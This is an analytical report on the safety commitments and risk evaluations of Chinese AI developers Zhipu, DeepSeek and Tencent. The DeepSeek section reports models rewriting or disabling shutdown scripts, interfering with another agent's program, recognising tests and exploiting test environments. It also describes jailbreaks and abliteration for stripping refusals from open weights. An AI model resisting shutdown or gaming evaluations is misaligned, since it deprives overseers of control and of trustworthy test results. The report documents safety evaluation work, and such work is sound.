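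The same analyst gave a partial reply, saying that Chinese developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators and would probably tell them about a very dangerous model before releasing it, for fear of a crackdown otherwise. This could restrain developers, though outsiders would see little of it. But a developer must first know that its model is dangerous, which is difficult without testing it. Another ChinaTalk analyst pointed out that the people with the expertise to brief the government also have a stake in the AI race.

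The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) reports that industry insiders say Chinese companies reduce risks in their own way and that people should not judge them by Western standards. This argument is reasonable for content rules, since countries disagree on what a chatbot may say, but it is much weaker for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks because a pathogen is equally dangerous in any country.

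Chinese testing bodies have begun to cover more of these risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT updated its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026. The original covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications, and the new version gives much more attention to frontier risks. TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety, which could speed up national standards. If regulators required a test like CAICT's before registration, SemiAnalysis's argument would be much weaker.

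China plans a law covering the full life cycle of AI. The 2023 measures apply only to services open to the public, and the new law could close that gap if it covers training and internal testing. In a July 2026 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, President Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. TC260 used almost the same words two months later. Reuters also reported that month, according to ChinaTalk, that regulators were considering restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models.

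ChinaTalk's four analysts disagreed about what would happen next. Two thought the most likely outcome was a staged release, in which ministries and trusted companies would get a very capable model first. A third gave a 45% chance each to a staged release and an ordinary release with little interference. The fourth thought the government would most likely keep such a model secret. These were guesses, but all four analysts assumed that Beijing could intervene without a specific law on dangerous capabilities.

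### What companies promised in Seoul

Voluntary pledges address frontier risk more directly than Chinese law does. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in February that 01.AI, the start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, had joined the commitments.

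The signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout development and use, including before release. They also promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how they would stay below them. For example, a company might set its threshold for biological risk at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen. If tests showed that a new model had reached this point, the company would need safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

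In the most demanding promise, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this in time for the next summit in France, and to assign people and resources to carry it out. The pledge is voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds, so a careless company could set them very high, though publication at least allows outsiders to notice.

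### What Chinese companies promised in December 2024

Seven months later, the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body that CAICT runs, published its own pledge. According to the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the first 17 signatories were:

- the technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, iFlytek and 360;
- the AI developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm;
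- the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the latter through its AI subsidiary;
- Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud-computing subsidiary.

Of the companies this report compares with ByteDance, Moonshot is the main one missing from the list. Shanghai AI Laboratory is also missing, but it is a research institute and the list consists of companies.

The first of the six commitments matters most for The Paper's claim. Signatories promised to "establish safety teams or organizational structures", appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and security, and have specialised teams assess risks within the company. They also promised to set "realistic" risk baselines, take appropriate precautions with open-source releases, and manage risks throughout a model's development and use.

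ByteDance joined this promise through Volcano Engine almost two years before Seed announced its department. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba also joined. If any of these other four had kept the promise by the autumn of 2026, it already had staff whose job was AI safety, and ByteDance was not the first Chinese developer to have such staff.

But the wording can be read more narrowly. "Organizational structures" could include a committee, and a compliance office with a few AI specialists might count as a specialised team. The companies did not promise a department inside the lab that builds the models, or one that does alignment research. Volcano Engine could have met the commitment with a team of its own that had no authority over Seed. By signing, these companies accepted the need for safety staff, but finding out what each one set up requires evidence from that company.

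In the second commitment, the companies promised to have experts attack their models before every release or update. They would give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and uses in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitment does not mention CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could, for example, test the quality of its model's medical advice without checking whether the model gives dangerous biological advice.

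The third and fourth commitments concern data and infrastructure. Companies would look for poisoned training data, encrypt business data and restrict access to it, test their systems for weaknesses, and prepare for security incidents. These measures make theft and sabotage harder, but much of this is ordinary corporate security.

The fifth commitment promises more transparency about safety measures and about a model's abilities, suitable uses and limitations. A company can warn the public of risks through model documentation or a service agreement, so it need not publish test results. In the sixth, companies promise to research risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and to share their findings. This is the closest the pledge comes to addressing loss of control, but it sets no condition for release.

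### How the two pledges compare

The Carnegie Endowment noted strong similarities between the Chinese and Seoul pledges, including red-teaming for severe threats, openness about capabilities and organisational structures for safety. However, the Chinese pledge lacks the promises that would most restrict a company. CAICT and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions, issued a revised version of the Chinese pledge in July 2025. The table compares the Seoul pledge with both Chinese versions.

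| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | China, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible staff | Assign roles and resources | Set up safety teams or structures; name a leader | Same |
| Risk assessment | Throughout development and use, including before release | Throughout development and use | Same |
| Risk limits | Thresholds for intolerable severe risk | "Realistic" baselines, undefined | Same |
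| Testing | Evaluate severe risks; attack testing | Attack testing before release or update; focus on general abilities and five fields | Same |
| If safeguards fail | Do not develop or deploy | No equivalent promise | No equivalent promise |
| Publication | Safety framework, abilities and limitations | Safety measures, abilities and limitations | Same |
| Security | Protect unreleased model parameters | Protect data and infrastructure | Same |
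| Frontier research | Research on risks to society | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" | Misuse in frontier fields and high-risk situations |
| Cooperation | Share information with companies and governments | No separate promise | International exchange on risks and good practice |

If a Chinese developer that signed only the domestic pledge found that its model gives serious help with a biological weapon, it could record the result and release the model anyway. Releasing it might break the developer's promise to manage risks, depending on how one reads "realistic" baselines, but the developer made no explicit promise to stop. A developer that signed the Seoul commitments would, in the same position, have to explain why the risk was still below its threshold.

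The Chinese pledge is more specific in one respect, because it requires a named leader and specialised teams. A company can meet the Seoul commitment on roles and resources without creating a new unit. The Chinese signatures are therefore better evidence of who had a safety team first, though the Seoul signatures are more useful for judging whether that team could delay a release.

### The revised pledge and the dispute over compliance

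CAICT's Yu Xiaohui and others presented the revised pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps most of the earlier text, including the commitment on safety teams. It adds a promise to study AI misuse in frontier fields and prevent it in high-risk situations, and a seventh commitment, on international cooperation.

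The revision also drops the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", the only wording that pointed towards a system escaping control, and gives more prominence to misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm. CnAISDA did not explain the change. Officials probably did not lose interest in systems escaping control, since TC260 gave that risk a prominent place in its framework the same year. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank also raised misuse at the conference, warning about AI's possible use in CBRN weapons.

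*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) said that companies around the world had a patchy record on the Seoul commitments and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. The judgment about Chinese signatories covers Zhipu and, if it had joined by then, 01.AI, but not ByteDance or DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul. The paper also noted that DeepSeek was missing from the "second round" of the Chinese commitments.

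A reader commented beneath the article that it was "highly misleading". The reader said the second round was the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original promises, and linked to a CAICT page.

CAICT's announcement gives some support to the reader's account. It presents the revised pledge as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, names no companies that signed it, and includes a promise to work with "signatory companies" to implement it. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had withdrawn from anything. But the reader's account does not rebut the criticism about the separate Seoul pledge, and a company's description of its own safety work does not establish that the work is adequate.

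Independent checking would help, and CAICT planned to follow up the pledge through both disclosure and testing. It has the technical experience to do this. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes its central role in national standards, safety evaluations and corporate commitments. But CAICT also leads the pledge, runs the alliance's secretariat and depends on companies' cooperation, so it has reasons to present the results as a success. CnAISDA was not equipped to take over the work. Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that it had no dedicated staff or budget.

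## Zhipu: early commitments and staged release

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, develops the GLM family of models and publishes the weights of its main ones. It went public in January 2026. In 2024 it signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese industry pledge. These early commitments make it one of the companies more likely to have had a safety department before ByteDance.

### The missing safety framework

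Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it appears not to have done so, then or since. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) cites an accountability tracker that had found no evidence by the deadline that Zhipu had acted on any of the five main areas of the Seoul commitments. Ten months after the deadline, Zhipu still highlighted its signing of the commitments in its share prospectus.

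Without a framework, Zhipu has no published thresholds against which to judge its later decisions. A framework might have committed the company, for example, to not publishing the weights of a model that could break into a well-defended company network unaided. Nobody outside Zhipu knows what test result would lead it to withhold a model.

In 2024, Zhipu's leaders also signed statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on severe AI risks. Chief executive Zhang Peng signed one on "red lines" that AI should not cross, and co-founder Tang Jie signed one calling AI safety a global public good. The signatures are evidence that both men took the subject seriously before it became popular among Chinese developers, but they did not commit Zhipu to any particular test or team.

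### Superalignment before October 2026

Tang was using the language of alignment research well before ByteDance named its alignment department. In 2025 Tang co-authored a position paper on "superalignment", a term OpenAI popularised for the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. The paper proposed a conceptual framework for the problem, which a few researchers can do without a department.

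Tang returned to the subject in a letter to employees on 11 July 2026, arguing that work on superintelligence and superalignment must advance together. The letter launched a research plan called "Touch High". TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines “Touch High” plan for AGI research* (2026) lists its four priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". Inferential Gap prefers to translate the last phrase as safety governance "to the highest standard".

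Tang planned to spend about ten billion, presumably yuan (roughly $1.5 billion), on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. If they succeed, they might be able to tell whether a model's good behaviour in a test is deceptive, though sceptics argue that the field has produced few practical results.

The sum is large even for a company that had just raised about $4 billion by selling new shares. But the letter also had a financial purpose, because Zhipu's shares had had a volatile week and Tang had to persuade staff and investors that expensive research should come before short-term revenue. Inferential Gap sensibly suggested checking the promise by watching whether Zhipu starts hiring substantial numbers of interpretability researchers.

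Zhipu does not appear to have announced a standing superalignment team, with a head and staff, before October 2026. The 2025 paper was research and the 2026 letter was a statement of intent, so neither disproves The Paper's claim about ByteDance. Zhipu may still have a safety team, since it signed the Chinese industry pledge, but it has not publicly identified one or its leader.

Zhipu's visible frontier risk work seems to be done by the people who train and test its models, together with outside security specialists. It is not known who they report to on safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority in its own right. Zhipu's work on GLM-5.3 only partly fits this sector-wide finding.

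### What Zhipu tested in GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from further training. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company had expected. Inferential Gap finds the word "emergent" a little misleading, because Zhipu had deliberately added data and practice environments for finding vulnerabilities, and only the speed of the improvement was a surprise.

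The model card reports three cyber tests. CyberGym measures whether a model can find known flaws in software. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test the harder step of turning a flaw into a working attack. For example, a model might find that a program crashes when opening an oversized file, then use the crash to run its own code on the victim's computer.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
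|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (41 tasks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit (tasks solved out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (tasks solved out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym by less than one percentage point in a single run, so the top three models are roughly level. It remained well behind the American models at building attacks, but it was catching up quickly. GLM-5.2 came out on 22 June, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, so Zhipu more than doubled its ExploitBench score in under eight weeks.

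Zhipu tried to make its CyberGym results meaningful by removing records of past code changes, where an agent might have found the answer, and letting the agent reach only a short list of websites.

These tests measure GLM-5.3's capabilities, but Zhipu published much less about what the model will refuse to do. The model card has no results on how often the model refuses requests to attack someone, or how easily jailbreaks bypass its refusals. It also has no tests of CBRN risks or loss of control. Most of its other benchmarks cover coding, office tasks and general knowledge.

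Lü (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, reports that Zhipu had worked with more than ten outside security teams since GLM-5.2, including groups from Tsinghua University, the security firm Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) also lists Nankai University and several smaller security firms. Zhipu and these teams identified 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Lü reports that 1,097 of these were of medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes more than 1,000 as "critical and high".

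The Chinese coverage calls this work red-team testing, but the teams were using the model to attack other people's software, not attacking the model itself. Their results are good evidence that GLM-5.3's abilities extend beyond benchmarks, but they give little indication of whether a criminal could get the model to help.

### The two-week delay

The delay applied to the weights, not the whole model. Axios mentions a programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to Inferential Gap, customers could also already use GLM-5.3 through two of Zhipu's coding products. Zhipu planned to offer API access next and release the weights last, after the safety evaluations and red-team tests.

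While the model ran only on Zhipu's servers, a separate classifier looked for harmful cyber activity, and a monitor checked the model's written reasoning for the same thing. Zhipu could also have closed an abusive customer's account or withdrawn the model.

Zhipu published the weights on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement. IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence allows people to run the model on their own computers, modify it and use it commercially. Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service must undergo a security review. A small group of hackers running the model privately would not need a review, and would probably not comply with a licence that required one.

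Even this condition does not apply to GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu first offered Flash anonymously as "Ox Alpha", then released its weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no restrictions on users.

Zhipu does not appear to have published the findings of its two-week review. The release on schedule might mean that the evaluators found nothing serious, that Zhipu fixed whatever they found, or that the date was never in doubt. Inferential Gap argued at the time that Zhipu should not have set a date, so that evaluators could take as long as they needed.

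Inferential Gap nevertheless believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons. It was new for a developer to give a specific danger as its reason for waiting and to do extra testing because of it. The wait itself was not unusual, since Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after customers could first use the model, apparently for technical reasons, and Zhipu waited only three days longer.

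Zhipu's delay is stronger evidence of power over a release than ByteDance has offered, since Zhipu did hold something back. But the decision covered only one model, and Zhipu has not published a rule requiring the same delay for future releases or said who could have extended this one.

### What staging can achieve with open weights

A delay gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them. Zhipu could see how customers tried to misuse GLM-5.3 on its servers and train the model to refuse those requests before publishing the weights. If the tests had gone badly enough, it could have kept the weights private.

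Defenders can also use the time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that scans open-source projects for flaws at their maintainers' request, and began reporting the flaws its partners had found to China's national vulnerability databases. Two weeks is very short for such repairs. At launch, 53 of the 2,436 flaws were listed as disclosed (baeke.info, 2026), while Zhipu was keeping the other 2,383 secret to give maintainers time to respond. If many of those were still unfixed on 28 August, anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could start using it to look for them.

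Staged release stops working once the weights are public. The classifier and the reasoning monitor run on Zhipu's servers, so a downloaded copy has only the refusals Zhipu trained into it. Zhipu calls this training "deep safety alignment" and wants it to reduce abuse without blocking legitimate defensive work.

Those refusals are fairly easy to remove. In a technique called abliteration, a user finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it, without retraining the model. Evaluators of an open-weight model should therefore remove its refusals first, as an attacker would, and then measure how much harm the model can do. Zhipu had not said whether its evaluation would include removing the refusals.

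Someone with enough computing power could also make GLM-5.3 more dangerous than it was on release. Zhipu more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score without changing the base model, and others can now train GLM-5.3 further in the same way. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, shows 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three versions that users have trained further. In its release announcement, Zhipu acknowledged that no developer can guarantee control over published weights.

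Some other AI developers stage releases more cautiously. Thinking Machines Lab may stop a staged release before publishing the weights, depending on test results and whether the outside world is ready. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, and keep this requirement after launch.

But restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because safeguards kept the leading American models from helping. An open model was useful because nobody else could block the request. This is a good reason to give defenders reliable access to capable models, though it doesn't show that everyone should have the weights after two weeks.

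### Tang Jie's statements and Zhipu's actions

Tang wrote in the July letter that safety constraints must become stronger as models become more capable. Zhipu partly followed this principle a month later, when a jump in cyber ability led to extra tests and a delay. But the constraints on GLM-5.3 were strongest while it was on Zhipu's servers and weakest after 28 August, even though the model had not become less capable.

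Another of Tang's arguments helps explain that choice. In an internal memo described in The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, Tang wrote that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. This is plausible for software flaws, because many people can find and repair them. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because a single group could cause enormous harm and there may be no quick repair. Zhipu has published no test that would show whether GLM-5.3 poses that risk.

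Tang has also spoken about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes Tang as saying that this will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe. Cooperation is especially difficult for Zhipu because in 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations subject to export restrictions, and Western institutions may hesitate to work with it.

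"Fully self-training" is one of the four priorities in Tang's own research plan. This could mean something as modest as a model that writes its own practice problems, but the research moves toward what Tang says no country can make safe alone. Zhipu has not said how far it would take this work before countries cooperate on making it safe.

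## DeepSeek: internal evaluations and an outside assessment

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, became famous in January 2025 for R1, a freely downloadable model that reasons in writing before it answers. For most of the next two years, it disclosed little about how it assessed severe risks. In late 2026 it paid for an outside assessment of its flagship model, V4 Pro, and then published a policy on when it would withhold a model's weights.

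The first sign of internal testing came in September 2025, when the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks. The Post relied on anonymous sources, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. DeepSeek did not publish the results or respond to requests for comment, and details of the scope and timing were unavailable.

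The anonymous sourcing makes it plausible that DeepSeek ran some tests, but it doesn't show that they were thorough. Readers can't tell whether the information came from an employee who saw the results or from someone who wanted DeepSeek to look responsible. Chang and Hsiao say the tests concerned risks to public safety and social stability, which could include the political content that Chinese regulators already require companies to check. They also report that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. If so, DeepSeek's silence reveals little about how much testing it did.

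That same month, DeepSeek's researchers described safety tests in a paper on R1 in *Nature*. They compared R1 with other leading models on standard sets of harmful questions and rated its built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 did better when combined with DeepSeek's risk control system, a filter that screens conversations on the company's service. The researchers acknowledged that jailbreaks could still get R1 to produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that users could weaken a public model's safeguards by training it further.

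The paper is better evidence than the Post's report because DeepSeek published the results under its own name. But the tests mostly concerned harmful answers, so they have little bearing on whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself or resist being shut down. DeepSeek also didn't publish the results until eight months after R1's release.

### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned a much broader outside assessment from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. The resulting *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The testers compared the model with its April predecessor and with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

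DeepSeek and Concordia agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to change or block the findings. These terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence an assessor, although a firm that sells evaluations still has an interest in being hired again. Several of the published findings are unflattering to DeepSeek, which is some evidence that the arrangement worked.

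Concordia published its findings on 25 November, too late to affect the model's release. DeepSeek had made this version available on 13 August (it-daily, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*). Tencent, by contrast, had outside firms test its Hy4 model before release (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. Concordia's main concerns about misuse were cyberattacks and biology. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target without human help. It scored higher than human experts or other human baselines on some biological benchmarks, and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. These skills are useful both to medical researchers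 and to someone developing a weapon.

The testers measured both V4 Pro's ability to manipulate and its inclination to do so. It was worse than its predecessor at covert manipulation because its attempts were easier to spot. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor, but still clearly less often than the other models.

V4 Pro was weakest at resisting deliberate attacks. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when the testers used adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker changes approach after each failure. Guardrails, the filters a provider runs around a model, improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

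As with GLM-5.3, a downloaded copy comes without those guardrails. According to Stan, the American research group FAR.AI had already found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in a stress test. Concordia tested the model only by sending it requests and reading the responses (black-box testing), so its results don't show how dangerous V4 Pro could become if a skilled user trained a downloaded copy further.

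### Resistance to shutdown

The assessment's findings on loss of control attracted the most press attention. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. But the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, and in 12% with them. TC260 had described this behaviour in its safety framework two months earlier.

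Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had found something similar in another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story, covers 34 evaluations Fangcun ran on the model. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API and received no money, computing power or special access from the company. Its tests ended on 25 October, eight days after the model's release.

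Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with it. Fangcun's researchers thought the model's drive to finish a job could override its caution.

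The fall from 39% to 2% supports their explanation. If the model firmly aimed to stay switched on, one sentence would probably not change that, but a model that puts its task first might only need to be told that shutdown takes priority. The problem still matters because many people who set up an agent won't think to include that sentence. V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, in the week after its release.

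Both groups warned that the models often appeared to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently in its shutdown tests, so the 40% figure could be too low or too high. A model that recognises a test can hide bad behaviour, as TC260 had warned, but it might also tamper with a script more readily because the situation seems unreal. Concordia also sometimes saw V4 Pro look up answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though it found few cases where the model had used an exact shortcut.

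### When DeepSeek would withhold weights

On 3 December, eight days after Concordia published its findings, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", its term for largely the same thing as frontier risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng Qian, 2026) lists four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek plans to assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

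DeepSeek will then place the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other developers' models. It will decide separately for each area, because a model with average overall scores could still be unusually good at, say, cyberattacks.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
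| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a margin of safety, and approval by the ethics committee |

Red lines serve the same purpose as the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). They depend on where people will use the model, who might cause harm and what it would enable them to do.

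ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will approve online services and open-weight releases separately, so it could offer a model on its own servers, behind guardrails, and keep the weights private. Before any open-weight release, DeepSeek will also test the model without external guardrails in all four areas, which is a sensible precaution given how much V4 Pro's safety depended on those guardrails.

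The comparison with other models is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal can already download a better hacking model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek adds little danger. But an agent that ignores shutdown commands can cause an accident wherever someone uses it, and a more dangerous agent elsewhere doesn't make that less likely. The standard also becomes looser whenever another developer publishes a more dangerous model. DeepSeek partly addresses this by promising to record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk.

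Concordia placed V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight models in every area, so the model would probably have qualified as L1. DeepSeek could then have published the weights without the committee's approval, despite the shutdown results. The standard assessment might still have stopped the release, because DeepSeek says it will not go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable. However, the company has not published a numerical threshold for unacceptable risk.

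For L3 models, DeepSeek requires only an "internally documented" margin of safety. *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company bases its red lines on expert judgment and expects to revise them as opinion develops. This is reasonable where experts disagree, but ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis, so outsiders may have to rely most heavily on the company's word for its most dangerous models.

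The policy's status is also unclear. On 4 December, Guancha noticed that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website, and relied on copies that social media users had saved. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or it may be correcting the text. In August, according to it-daily, it also posted and then took down a short note about V4 Pro's improved abilities as an agent.

### The safety team and the ethics committee

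The policy contains the clearest public evidence that DeepSeek has a safety team. In it, the company says it has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Liu Xiaojie (2026) adds in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has a chair and two vice-chairs and can invite outside experts.

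DeepSeek has not named the safety team's head, given its size or explained whom it reports to. The team's Chinese name uses the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so the team may mainly work on security. It is also unclear when DeepSeek created the team or the committee. DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry pledge, which includes a commitment on safety teams, in December 2024, so either could predate ByteDance's department.

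The committee oversees the policy and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. It can refuse an open-weight release at L2 or L3, and ByteDance has disclosed no comparable power for Seed's department. DeepSeek also requires safety evaluators to be independent of the people who manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. But the committee also includes people from the model and product teams, and DeepSeek has not explained how it reaches decisions or whether management can overrule it. Liu doubts that companies will follow such rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

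The committee is not known to have delayed or refused a release. The next major model will be a good test because DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with each release, summarising the safety results, including any outside evaluations, and giving the reasons for releasing the model. If the card also names the tier in each risk area, readers can check whether the committee had to approve the weights.

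SemiAnalysis found no public statement on safety by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in the period it reviewed. This contrasts with Tang Jie at Zhipu, but it is weak evidence of indifference because Liang rarely speaks in public about anything.

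## Tencent: the Hy4 system card

Tencent, the Shenzhen company that owns the messaging app WeChat, launched its flagship model Hy4 on 4 November 2026. Sixteen days later it published the weights and a system card. According to Thorbecke, the card is 81 pages long, and Tencent is the first major Chinese AI company to publish a system card with independent evaluations of frontier risks.

According to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), Hy4 has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It can take in about a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. It is the first model in Tencent's series that can operate a computer, through both typed commands and on-screen windows. An agent with this ability could organize a user's files, but it could also delete the wrong folder.

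### The results Tencent announced at launch

At launch, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights "in the coming days", along with system cards focused on cybersecurity and biological safety. It had already reached its main conclusions. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, reports that Tencent's own specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it increased the risk of people breaking into software or getting round defences, and that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reports that Hy4's biological abilities were well below high-risk thresholds.

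The two versions of the biological result could come from different tests. Testers can find out whether a model makes an experiment easier by giving two groups of people the same laboratory task, letting only one group use the model, and comparing how far each gets. They can check a model against a threshold by scoring its answers to a set of questions and seeing whether the total stays below a chosen figure. Scoring answers is much cheaper, but a model that does well on written questions may be little help with practical problems in the laboratory, such as cell cultures that keep dying.

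These accounts do not give the threshold or say who chose it. If Tencent set it at the point where a model can design a new pathogen, a model well below it might still help a novice grow a known one. Similarly, the meaning of the finding of no "increased" hacking risk depends on whether Tencent compared Hy4 with a search engine, its own earlier models or the strongest open-weight model available.

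Tencent's launch statement reports a finance test well. Tencent arranged a blind comparison in which 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, judged models on 579 real tasks. It published Hy4's score of 3.04 alongside those of three Chinese competitors, the best of which scored 2.97. If Tencent described its biological tests in the same detail, readers could judge how much to trust the result.

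The outside evaluations could serve as a check on Tencent's conclusions, but neither Thorbecke nor TechNode names the evaluators or reports their scores, so the coverage does not show whether the evaluators agreed with Tencent. As Stan noted, the evaluators did their work before Hy4's release, so a bad result could still have changed what Tencent published.

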